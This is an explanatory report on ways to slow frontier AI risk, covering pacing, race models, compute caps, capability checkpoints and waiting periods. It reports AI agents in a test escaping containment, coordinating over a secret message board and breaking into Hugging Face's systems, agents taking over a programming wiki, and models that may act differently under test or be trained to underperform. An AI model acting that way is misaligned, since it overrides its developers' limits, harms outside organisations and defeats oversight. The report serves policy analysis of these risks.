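# Options for slowing the growth of frontier AI risk: a U.S.-China agreement, antitrust reform, or voluntary restraint by developers

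## What slowing frontier AI means and how the three options arose

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the few companies that build them. In the United States in 2026, those companies are chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI (called SpaceXAI in more recent reports). Their newest models work as agents that carry out long computer tasks, such as writing and testing software, with little supervision. They also do a growing share of the work of building the next models. In the summer of 2026, the heads of several of these companies said publicly that capabilities were advancing faster than the means to keep them safe. The debate then turned to who could slow that advance, and how.

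### Pacing, pausing and the growth of risk

Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. A pause is a complete stop to training or releasing models above some level, either for a set time or until some condition is met. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, insists on this difference in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the essay at the centre of the present debate. Under pacing as he describes it, companies keep training models but take adequate time to safeguard them and to align them, which means training them to do what their developers and users intend. Outside evaluators confirm that the companies have done so. Pacing is harder to write into a promise or a law than a pause, because somebody has to decide what speed is adequate, whereas a pause sets a limit that a company either has or hasn't crossed.

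Much of the urgency comes from recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build better AI systems. It is "full" when no human takes part. Partial self-improvement already exists. Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* explains that AI systems write software, analyse experiments and help to develop later models while humans remain in control. The worry is that as humans do less of this work, each generation of models could shorten the wait for the next. Gains in capability would then compound, while the human parts of safety work, such as finding out why a model misbehaved or agreeing on a rule, may take about as long as they do now.

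Risk does not necessarily grow at the same rate as capability, though. A model that can find flaws in software is potentially dangerous, but how dangerous it is in practice depends on how carefully its developer trained it, what it will refuse to do, who has access to it and how well its test environment contains it. In a sequel dated November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of those who build and govern AI, and rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster. If he is right, they can slow the growth of risk either by delaying capabilities or by developing safeguards faster. The value of a delay also depends on how people use it, because much the same risk will arrive a year later if nobody uses the extra year to improve the safeguards.

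The two routes are linked, because better models can also speed up work on safeguards. Researchers study misbehaviour in the models they have, and they increasingly use AI agents to help. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a commentator who used to think slowing down was pointless. He changed his mind when he saw how much agents had sped up the best alignment researchers he knew, and he now thinks six extra months might determine the outcome. The same observation also supports an argument against slowing early, since extra time is worth much less before models are good enough to study or to help with the research. The timing of a slowdown therefore matters as well as its length, and people have disagreed about the timing since 2023.

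### The 2023 letter

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on existential risks from AI, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) in March of that year. The letter asked all AI labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio signed it. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), the institute explained that it was not calling for a ban on AI research in general or the withdrawal of products already on the market. No pause followed, as MIT Technology Review's *Six months on from the pause letter* (2023) observed that September.

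Amodei still thinks the 2023 proposal made little sense, because researchers could not have made good use of the time. Models then could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of much deception or of serious cyberattacks, so he compares studying their alignment risks to doing human psychology on bacteria. Another weakness of the letter was that it tied the pause to the calendar and to a comparison with GPT-4, rather than to capabilities that models had demonstrated. The research paper *Coordinated Pausing* made this point about the early calls for a moratorium, and proposed that developers pause when tests reveal dangerous capabilities. In a survey of 51 experts that the paper cites, 93% thought labs should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

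### The Hugging Face incident

An incident in July 2026 was of the kind such tests are supposed to catch. On 16 July Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data that developers share, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company did not know whose agent it was. Five days later OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible, as reported in The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

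OpenAI had been testing the cybersecurity skills of several models. OpenAI said the models, running with reduced safeguards, communicated through unauthorised channels, gained access to the internet and entered other organisations' systems, contrary to the goals of their tasks. Hugging Face, one of those organisations, later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from the intrusion, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part. Nobody was harmed, and the economic damage was minimal.

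OpenAI attributes the Hugging Face breach mainly to an internal research model that it had not released, so a rule that governed only the release of models would not have prevented it. CyberScoop's *Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the company traced the behaviour back to its research environment more than two months earlier and judged it a failure of alignment as much as of security, so stronger containment would have been only part of a remedy. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's technical report shows that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

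Independent evidence covers a shorter period. OpenAI asked two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their 91-page analysis focuses on how the agents worked together through a secret message board. The public depends on OpenAI's word for much of what happened earlier. OpenAI also kept quiet about a separate, earlier episode until researchers found it, according to Beatrice Nolan's *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (2026). In that episode, its agents took over a German programming wiki and made more than 15,000 edits.

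### The employees' letter

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's announcement, more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It said that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. It also said that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The signatories asked the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing AI development, which they said did not yet exist. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Dean Ball, a signatory who works on strategy at OpenAI, said he did not know whether or when a deliberate slowdown might be necessary, only that there had to be a plan for how to do it (quoted in Mowshowitz).

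The signatories included Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The list kept growing, and the programmer Simon Willison later gave the total as 1,324. A tally by Andrew Trask, which Mowshowitz also reproduces, used LinkedIn headcounts to estimate that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed. These shares are small, but co-founders and chief scientists signed at much higher rates, and xAI's staff were notably absent. The letter is good evidence of alarm among senior researchers but rather weak evidence about the workforce as a whole.

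Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, though OpenAI had a reservation about timing. The company expected that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future", according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that has long warned of extinction from AI, thought the whole statement was too soft. He said that experts disagree over whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%, and that if engineers disagreed this way about a bridge, the authorities would close it at once.

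### Amodei's essay of 12 September

Six weeks later, the debate was about whether to slow down now. In the second week of September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had previously worked at OpenAI, publicly resigned and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, a safety lead still at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, Nolan reports. Amodei published his essay that Saturday.

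He gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI has been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. The second is the Hugging Face incident. He thinks a more capable swarm of agents with the same misalignment could have caused catastrophic damage, and he worries that in six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked machines. He bases the first reason on the companies' own reports about their research. He extrapolates the second from one serious case and several milder ones, so one can find that case alarming and still doubt the timetable. He hopes to gain an extra year or two to work on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability.

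His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside assessors continuing, employee-like access to its systems and staff. These embedded evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help to assess the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei's precedent is the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once, and its evaluators may publish their findings without its editorial control.

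2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei expects legal obstacles to some of this, and wants the government's help, including antitrust waivers.

3. The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, above all China's. He would begin with narrow ones, such as a ban on AI assistance for biological weapons, and might go on to a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, as The Indian Express summarises the later part of the essay.

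The first step is meant to let others check whether a company is keeping its promises under the other two, and slows nothing by itself. Amodei also limits how much slowing he would accept. He wants democracies to keep as large a lead over autocracies as they can, so that they have room to slow down, and he thinks a global pause is unlikely, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*.

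The other chief executives answered within days. According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need for pacing and promised to match the embedded evaluators, but added the next day that companies need not wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation. Musk wrote that Amodei was right and then, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct and pointed to his own July proposal, which Infobae's *Los cuatro jefes de la IA ya coinciden en frenar* (2026) describes as an industry-funded standards body with federal oversight. The Associated Press' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls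 for a coordinated approach* (2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta declined to join a coordinated slowdown, saying that every lab already has the responsibility and the incentive to move at a safe pace, and cited Meta's delay of its Muse model.

This is less agreement than the headlines suggested. Musk's version in particular would leave untouched the sort of unreleased model that attacked Hugging Face.

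People outside the companies objected for different reasons. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) doubts that the industry should police itself, and notes that Anthropic is leading the race it proposes to slow and is preparing to go public. David Sacks, a technology investor, also questioned Amodei's motives, and others in the industry feared that regulation would crush competition. Senator Bernie Sanders thought pacing was far too weak a response. In a post carried in The Tribune's *Direction is correct*, he wrote that a driver heading for a cliff should brake, and he called for a treaty to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

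### The three options

Voluntary restraint by developers needs the fewest people to act. A company's leaders can delay a training run or hold back a model on their own authority, as OpenAI did when it paused training GPT-6 Astra for just over two weeks.

Congress, the federal competition agencies and the courts control antitrust reform. They could let rival companies agree on a slower pace, or change the conditions under which the companies compete. If such an agreement were allowed, the companies would still have to reach one.

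A U.S.-China agreement would require the two governments to negotiate limits, impose them on their own developers, and find some way to check on each other. They announced talks on AI in September 2026.

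## Why AI developers race, and what could weaken the race

All three options are meant to change the same incentive. A developer that slows down for safety is the only one that loses ground, while everyone, including its rivals, benefits from the lower risk of disaster. A small mathematical model from 2013 helps show what makes this incentive stronger or weaker, and so what a promise, a law or a treaty would have to change.

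### The 2013 model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c, with every value between 0 and μ equally likely. It then chooses its level of safety precautions, from s = 0 (none) to s = 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Capability mostly decides the race when μ is large, but a team can win by taking fewer precautions when μ is small.

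Each team values its own safe win at 1, a rival's safe win at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster. Enmity here is the gap between winning and losing to a safe rival, as a share of the gap between winning and disaster, so it need not involve hatred. A team that comes to fear disaster more has a lower e even if it likes its rivals no better.

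In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this close to the state of AI research in 2013, when people knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. All teams are then in the same position, choose the same s, and win with probability 1/n. To find s, suppose one team trims its precautions by a tiny amount ε:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Turning a loss into a win raises its payoff from s(1 − e) to s, a gain of s·e, so the expected gain is ε·s·e/μ.
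- With probability 1/n it would have won anyway, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The expected loss is ε/n.

Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, that is, when s·e/μ = 1/n. Since s can't exceed 1, the result is

s = min(1, μ/(n·e)).

This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. It also explains why crowded races are dangerous in the model. Cutting a corner raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has, but a team with many rivals will probably not be the one that builds the AI, so it gives less weight to the danger it adds.

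With μ = 1, two teams with enmity e = 1 choose a safety level of s = 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time. Four such teams choose s = 0.25, and it ends in disaster three times in four. Two teams with e = 0.5 take full precautions. For a given μ, the risk depends only on the product n·e, so halving the enmity reduces it as much as halving the number of teams.

### When teams can see how strong they are

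Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information makes the race more dangerous. With μ = 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 4 teams, e = 1 | 75% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble. When every capability is public, the danger comes from close races. Suppose the best team leads the next by Δ and sets its precautions at s. To overtake, the runner-up must set its own precautions Δ lower, which gives it a payoff of s − Δ. Losing gives it s(1 − e), where e is the fraction of the payoff a team loses when its rival wins instead. The two payoffs are equal at s = Δ/e, so the leader can raise its precautions to that level before the runner-up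 has a reason to overtake. With e = 1, a lead of 0.2 allows precautions of 0.2, and with e = 0.5 it allows 0.4.

The result about information depends partly on the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so a weaker team sometimes wins. Public knowledge of capabilities is then safer than private knowledge, except when a small lead almost guarantees a win. More information can ease a race when it shows that the rivals are far apart, and intensify it when it shows that they are close.

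They find both effects in the Cold War. The United States rushed to build long-range missiles in the late 1950s because it believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. In 1961, it learned that the Soviets had four, while it had 40. By contrast, Washington learned from the launch of Sputnik that it had underestimated Soviet progress, and rushed to catch up.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

In the 2013 model, somebody always builds the AI. A simpler game can be used to examine whether two rivals could both hold off. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes one in which each side either pauses or races. A side that races alone wins, and if both race, they have equal chances of winning. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability p. In the tables below, a safe win is worth 10, a loss −10, a disaster −90 and a mutual pause 0. Each cell gives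 side A's expected payoff, then side B's.

If p is 5%, the game is a prisoner's dilemma:

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 0, 0 | −14, 5 |
| A races | 5, −14 | −4.5, −4.5 |

Each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. If B pauses, A gets 5 by racing and 0 by pausing. If B races, A gets −4.5 by racing and −14 by pausing. Both sides therefore race, although both would prefer a mutual pause. A promise to pause has no value here unless the penalty for breaking it exceeds the 5 points gained by doing so. Verification is meant to catch cheating so that somebody can impose that penalty.

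If p is 20% and nothing else changes, the game becomes a stag hunt. The name comes from hunters who must work together to catch a stag, though each could catch a rabbit alone.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 0, 0 | −26, −10 |
| A races | −10, −26 | −18, −18 |

Each side now does best by copying the other, so mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable. A promise to pause can hold without any penalty for breaking it, provided the other side believes it, and verification serves to reassure each side. How much reassurance a side needs depends on the risk, p. At p = 20%, pausing is better for A if it thinks B is at least 44% likely to pause. At p = 11%, that threshold rises to 90%.

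The game switches where p equals the value of winning divided by the sum of that value and the badness of disaster. In this example, that is 10/(10 + 90), or 10%. The threshold would be 50% if disaster were only as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it were 99 times as bad. The badness of losing doesn't affect the threshold, but a worse loss raises the confidence each side needs before it pauses. This is a good reply to the claim that fear of China makes restraint irrational whatever the risk. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also disputes the prisoner's-dilemma view, partly on the grounds that racing makes an opponent more likely to race.

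The stag-hunt argument can fail, though, if the two sides disagree about p. If A estimates it at 20% and B at 5%, B will race whatever A does, and A, expecting this, does better to race too. An alarmed company or government therefore has to persuade its rival of the risk or change what the rival stands to gain.

### What later models add

Armstrong and colleagues assumed one prize, one possible disaster and one decision, with no chance to respond to rivals. Real developers earn money along the way, take risks with every model and watch one another for years.

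*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that earn continuing profits and can change their speed at any moment. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and the danger begins when the more capable firm gets ahead of it. Both firms race if that danger is low and pace themselves without any outside rule if it is high. At levels in between, either outcome can sustain itself, much as in a stag hunt. When the firms pace themselves, the follower keeps racing while the leader pauses until safety research or the follower catches up, so a leader that slows down can lose its lead.

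Fudenberg and Koh also reach a different conclusion about information. If a firm can hide its progress until it releases a model, it can build a lasting lead before its rival reacts, which makes cheating more attractive and pacing harder to sustain. Embedded evaluators would help by letting rivals learn of progress sooner. The two results are compatible. In the 2013 model, teams learn who is strong before making a single choice, and close rivals who know this are tempted to cut corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that sees its rival sprint can respond by sprinting too, which deters both from starting.

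The economists Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* that splitting the same resources among more firms shifts those resources from safety to speed. Past a critical number, firms keep racing even though they expect the technology to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that each firm would suffer from a catastrophe caused by a rival anyway, so it may as well try to win. If this is right, a chief executive can sincerely ask for common rules while racing as hard as anyone.

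*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to quantify the effect. In Gan's model, three racing labs take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common limit on the share of computing power that each lab spends on capability research, they take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 4%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% as assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, then adjusted how strongly speed improves a lab's odds of winning until the model reproduced the 18-month pace. The 69 months is a result of the model, so it is only as reliable as those assumptions.

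Gan's model also separates two motives for speed, the hope of winning the prize and indifference to the risk a lab imposes on others. The hope of winning accounts for about 65% of the extra danger from racing if the starting risk is 75%, or 44% if it is 25%. Making labs pay for the harm they might do would therefore leave much of the extra danger in place.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), argues that a moratorium on superintelligence can serve each country's own interest if its leaders think losing control would be bad enough. Racing is most likely when the two countries are nearly level. When the gap is large, the country ahead may pause while the one behind tries to overtake it. Two of the paper's authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a ban, but the paper describes the room for a moratorium as limited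 at present.

Laboratory evidence about the same pressures is thin. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes people playing a race over at least five rounds, in which unsafe choices raised a player's own risk of a setback. A taste for risk did not fully explain the unsafe choices, because players also responded to their opponent's behaviour and to falling behind. The experiment can't show whether people would be more or less careless if much of the harm fell on others, as it would in real AI development.

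### Which part of the race each option changes

Voluntary restraint by one developer doesn't change n or e, and its effect depends on whether rivals believe it. In a race between two teams with μ = 1 and e = 1, one team might commit to full precautions. If the other keeps its precautions at 0.5, it wins seven races in eight, and the chance of disaster falls only from 50% to 44%. If the other believes the commitment, its best reply is to raise its precautions to about 0.82, because it no longer has to take as much risk to win. The chance of disaster then falls to 12%, and both teams are better off than before.

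Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a credible commitment slows rivals down. Gan is less hopeful, finding that rivals slow only part of the way and that one lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. Embedded evaluators are another voluntary measure, but they work by letting outsiders see progress that a company would otherwise hide.

Antitrust reform could change n through mergers or break-ups. Allowing rivals to coordinate would leave n unchanged, but firms that choose their precautions together no longer gain by undercutting one another. Changing how firms share the rewards affects e. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the 2013 model to a promise by developers to share extraordinary profits. If such a promise lowered e from 1 to 0.25, four teams with μ = 1 would take full precautions.

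A U.S.-China agreement would lower e, the enmity between the competitors, if it convinced each government that coming second was tolerable. *The IAEA Solution* studies a bargain in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the prize is large, the bargain prevents a race only for some sizes of the gap between leader and laggard. Verification would change what the parties know about each other, and a binding limit would set their precautions directly. None of the three options would change μ much, because it depends on how much the technology rewards cutting corners.

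### How close the race is

In these models the size of a lead matters a great deal, and leads among American developers can be very short. Epoch AI, a research institute, tracks the best AI models on an index that combines many benchmarks. On this index, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the top score from OpenAI on 31 March 2025, and OpenAI's o3 took it back 16 days later. The two were 2.4 points apart, less than the uncertainty in the scores. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so 2.4 points is about two months of progress.

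Chinese developers are further behind. According to Epoch AI, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. More recently, 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* put the gap at six and a half months and estimated that the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) suggested that the gap could reach nine months.

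Other measures make the race look closer:

- Stanford's 2026 AI Index found a gap of 2.7% in performance between the best American and Chinese models, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026).
- Bloomberg Intelligence had the gap shrinking from 9% in May 2026 to 6% in June, as *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports.
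- China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3% in October.

These percentages are consistent with the lags in months. At 14 points a year, a seven-month lag is about eight points, or roughly 5% of a score near 150. Because a small percentage gap can represent half a year of work, the lag in months is more useful for judging how long anyone could slow down without falling behind.

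Easy tests also make the trailing competitor look closer to the leader than it is. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), a Bloomberg Businessweek article in Spanish, argues that China is closing the gap quickly. In its own test, seven models each built an online coffee shop, and most of the shops worked perfectly. The test could therefore hardly rank the models' abilities, but it did show that their prices differed. The job cost $11.91 with Moonshot's Kimi K3 and $48.99 with Anthropic's Fable 5.

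The number of competitors is also uncertain. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading American frontier developers and a changing group of dozens of Chinese developers. Many of the Chinese developers publish their models for anyone to download and build on. Epoch AI estimates that the best downloadable models have been only about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. An agreement among the leading American companies would leave all these other developers free to continue.

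An American company that slowed down alone could lose its lead to another American company within weeks, long before a Chinese developer caught up. If the American companies slowed down together, they could use their longer lead over China. But a lead of six or seven months allows a delay of only the same length, whether as a pause or as a slower pace over a longer period. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, so the rest would have to come from a wider lead, which is one aim of export controls, or from China slowing down as well.

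How much of its lead the United States should be willing to give up is a matter of judgement. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer (*Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*). If the United States always wants a larger lead, no lead will ever be large enough for it to slow down. Mowshowitz sees less danger in China catching up than Amodei does, because he doubts that China would then push the frontier forward quickly.

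### The race to the top

In all these models, safety work slows a developer down. Amodei accepts that commercial competition can drive standards down, but argues that a careful company can use the same competition to raise them. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and says it was part of the reason for founding Anthropic. The company publishes safety methods that others can adopt, and its good practices attract staff whom its rivals also want. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies nearly always become more interested in that practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

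He concedes that although the method works best for the leading company, being in the lead also speeds up the whole field. He claims the industry is still safer than it would be if Anthropic did not exist.

The 2013 model gives a rough idea of what that claim requires. With μ = 1 and e = 1, three teams choose a precaution level of 0.33, and adding a fourth team lowers it to 0.25. Suppose precautions also attract talent and customers, which restores part of the speed a team loses by taking them. That gain would have to restore a quarter of the lost speed for four teams to be as safe as three were, and more than a quarter for the newcomer to have improved safety.

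Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's strategy draws other companies into two races, one towards better practices and the other towards superintelligence. He believes the best practices are still far from adequate, which would make this a bad trade. He also points out that a company can set an example from second place, as Amodei concedes, so the strategy doesn't require Anthropic to lead. And he worries that job candidates may praise a practice because they think it will get them hired, which would give rival companies a false idea of what good researchers want.

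Most of the evidence for the race to the top is Amodei's own account of recruitment. OpenAI's promise to match Anthropic's embedded evaluators is a public example of one company following another. But that promise concerns oversight, and a company would give up much more by slowing down to match a rival.

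## What could be slowed, and how much time each limit buys

To slow AI down, a company or government has to limit something it can count or test. The main candidates are how much computing power goes into a model, what abilities the model shows, when it is released, and how much it helps build the next one. Developers can work around each of these limits, so the actual delay may be much shorter than planned.

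### Caps on computing power

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP, that a developer uses to train a model. A legislature or regulator sets a cap in advance, and no training run may exceed it. Compute caps are appealing because large runs need scarce chips and energy, which regulators can track, and because the size of a run has roughly predicted how capable the model will be (Caputo, 2025).

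A dispute over a related kind of threshold shows how hard it is to choose the figure. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed rules for developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and also either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, objects that today's frontier models take about 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times as much. The money conditions would exempt small companies, but the objection is fair in that it shows how quickly such numbers become outdated. Anthropic itself wants to move to capability thresholds eventually, because it expects the compute needed for a dangerous model to fall.

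A cap on training compute leaks in at least three ways:

- Better algorithms get more out of the same compute. If they halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, a developer under a fixed cap could after three years build what would once have taken eight times the permitted amount.
- Developers can spend more compute on running a model, for instance by letting it work longer on each problem, or connect it to other software and models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warns that capability increasingly comes from these additions, which a rule about training doesn't touch.
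- A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a method called distillation. The small model then inherits abilities that its own training compute would not suggest.

The final training run also uses only a small part of a developer's research compute, about 10% according to felipecalerof's blog post *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, though that estimate comes from one company in one year. Most algorithmic progress comes from the other 90%. The post therefore proposes a yearly cap on each company's total research compute, a rising tax just below the cap, and a separate cap on single runs so that no company can put its whole allowance into one model. Caps suit dangers that jump at some level of capability, because they limit the amount of compute, while taxes suit harms that grow smoothly, such as job losses, because they let the most valuable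 work continue.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used, would instead set the share of compute that companies devote to each use. Its *How to pace the US frontier* would require companies to spend perhaps 70% of their compute on serving outside customers and 25% on safety research whose results they publish, leaving 5% for making models more capable. Companies would keep most of their income, which makes this easier to accept than leaving chips idle. They could still cheat by stockpiling training data before the rule began, or by having a "customer" generate the data and send it back. The group would ban purchases of such data and put auditors inside the companies.

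### Capability checkpoints

A capability checkpoint restricts a model based on what it can do rather than on the inputs used to build it. Once tests show that the model has a specified ability, the developer may not train it further or deploy it until specified safety evidence exists. Developers already have voluntary versions. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with published safety policies, and the policies it first studied all used capability thresholds. Amodei wants a federal agency to set the thresholds and have the power to block a model even if it presents no imminent danger. According to NDTV Profit, he thinks limits on compute or on the use of AI in research would be easier to get around.

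A checkpoint delays a model until its developer can produce the required safety evidence, which could mean no delay if the evidence is ready, or years if nobody knows how to produce it. Its main attraction is that the delay is longest where the danger is least understood. But a checkpoint depends entirely on its tests, and *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) points out that evaluators have no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement, loss of control, or even skill with cyberattacks and biological weapons. The federal framework that the paper criticises would have a government body develop those methods later, together with the companies it is supposed to evaluate.

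Tests can also miss abilities. A capable model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and a company might deliberately train a model to do badly on one. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could detect such training by giving the model extra training on the tested tasks and seeing whether its scores jump. Even if a test measures a model's abilities accurately, the model can become more dangerous when somebody later gives it better tools.

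Two refinements are meant to measure danger more directly. *AI breakout time*, a post on LessWrong, proposes setting the limit so that a skilled and well-funded team would need at least some minimum time to get from permitted systems to gravely dangerous ones. The limit would have to tighten as algorithms improved. The AI Futures Project's preferred long-term rule is a ceiling on each company's chance of causing a catastrophe in the coming months, as estimated by independent assessors. This rule would reward companies for using safer designs as well as for going slowly, but it would depend on the judgement of assessors whom companies would lobby and governments might misuse.

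### Delayed release

Delaying a model's release restricts only who can use it once it is finished. The delay gives defenders time to prepare and rivals less opportunity to distil the model. The developer usually picks the release date, but a government can intervene. In June 2026 the White House imposed export controls that shut down access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, as Mowshowitz recounts in *AI #173*.

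Delaying a model's public release does little to slow the frontier, because the developer can keep using the model to build its successor. The delay may even create a new danger. Fist and Khan write in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that a developer's own staff seem to get its strongest models several weeks, and sometimes months, ahead of its customers. If progress sped up, the same delay would mean a much larger gap in ability, and therefore in power, between a company and everyone else.

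### How fast capabilities grow

The value of a delay depends on the rate of growth, and estimates of that rate differ by a factor of two or more. Most use the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Fist and Khan, of the think tank Institute for Progress, say time horizons in software engineering are doubling every seven months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts the doubling time at roughly four months, and METR's January 2026 estimate was about three months for the period since 2024. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of period, because growth has been faster since 2024 than over the longer record.

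Suppose an ability doubles every T months and a delay lasts d months. At any later date, the ability is then lower than it would have been by a factor of 2^(d/T):

| Delay | T = 3 months | T = 4 months | T = 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.11 | 1.08 | 1.05 |
| Six weeks | 1.38 | 1.27 | 1.15 |
| 90 days | 1.98 | 1.67 | 1.34 |
| One year | 16 | 8 | 3.3 |

If a frontier model can do ten-hour tasks and the doubling time T is four months, then without a delay the frontier would reach 10.8 hours after 14 days, 16.7 hours after 90 days and 80 hours after a year. Epoch AI's index has risen by about 14 points a year, which is about half a point in 14 days and three and a half points in 90 days. The uncertainty in the index's scores exceeds 2.4 points, so the effect of a two-week delay would be too small to detect.

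A model that handles tasks 1.67 times as long could be barely more dangerous, or far more than 1.67 times as dangerous. The table also assumes that all progress stops during the delay and that developers do not make up the lost progress afterwards. Both assumptions overstate the benefit of a delay, the first most clearly for a waiting period.

### The waiting period

A waiting period is a fixed time during which a developer may not use a new frontier model to improve later ones. In November 2026, Anthropic adopted a 14-day waiting period that starts when it finishes training any model that advances the frontier. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Amodei calls this an experiment, and work on safety and security is exempt. Amodei proposes a legally required period of "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", which an agency could lengthen substantially. The law would probably include narrow exceptions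 for safety work. According to Hot Air, he compares the waiting period to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear chain reaction from running away.

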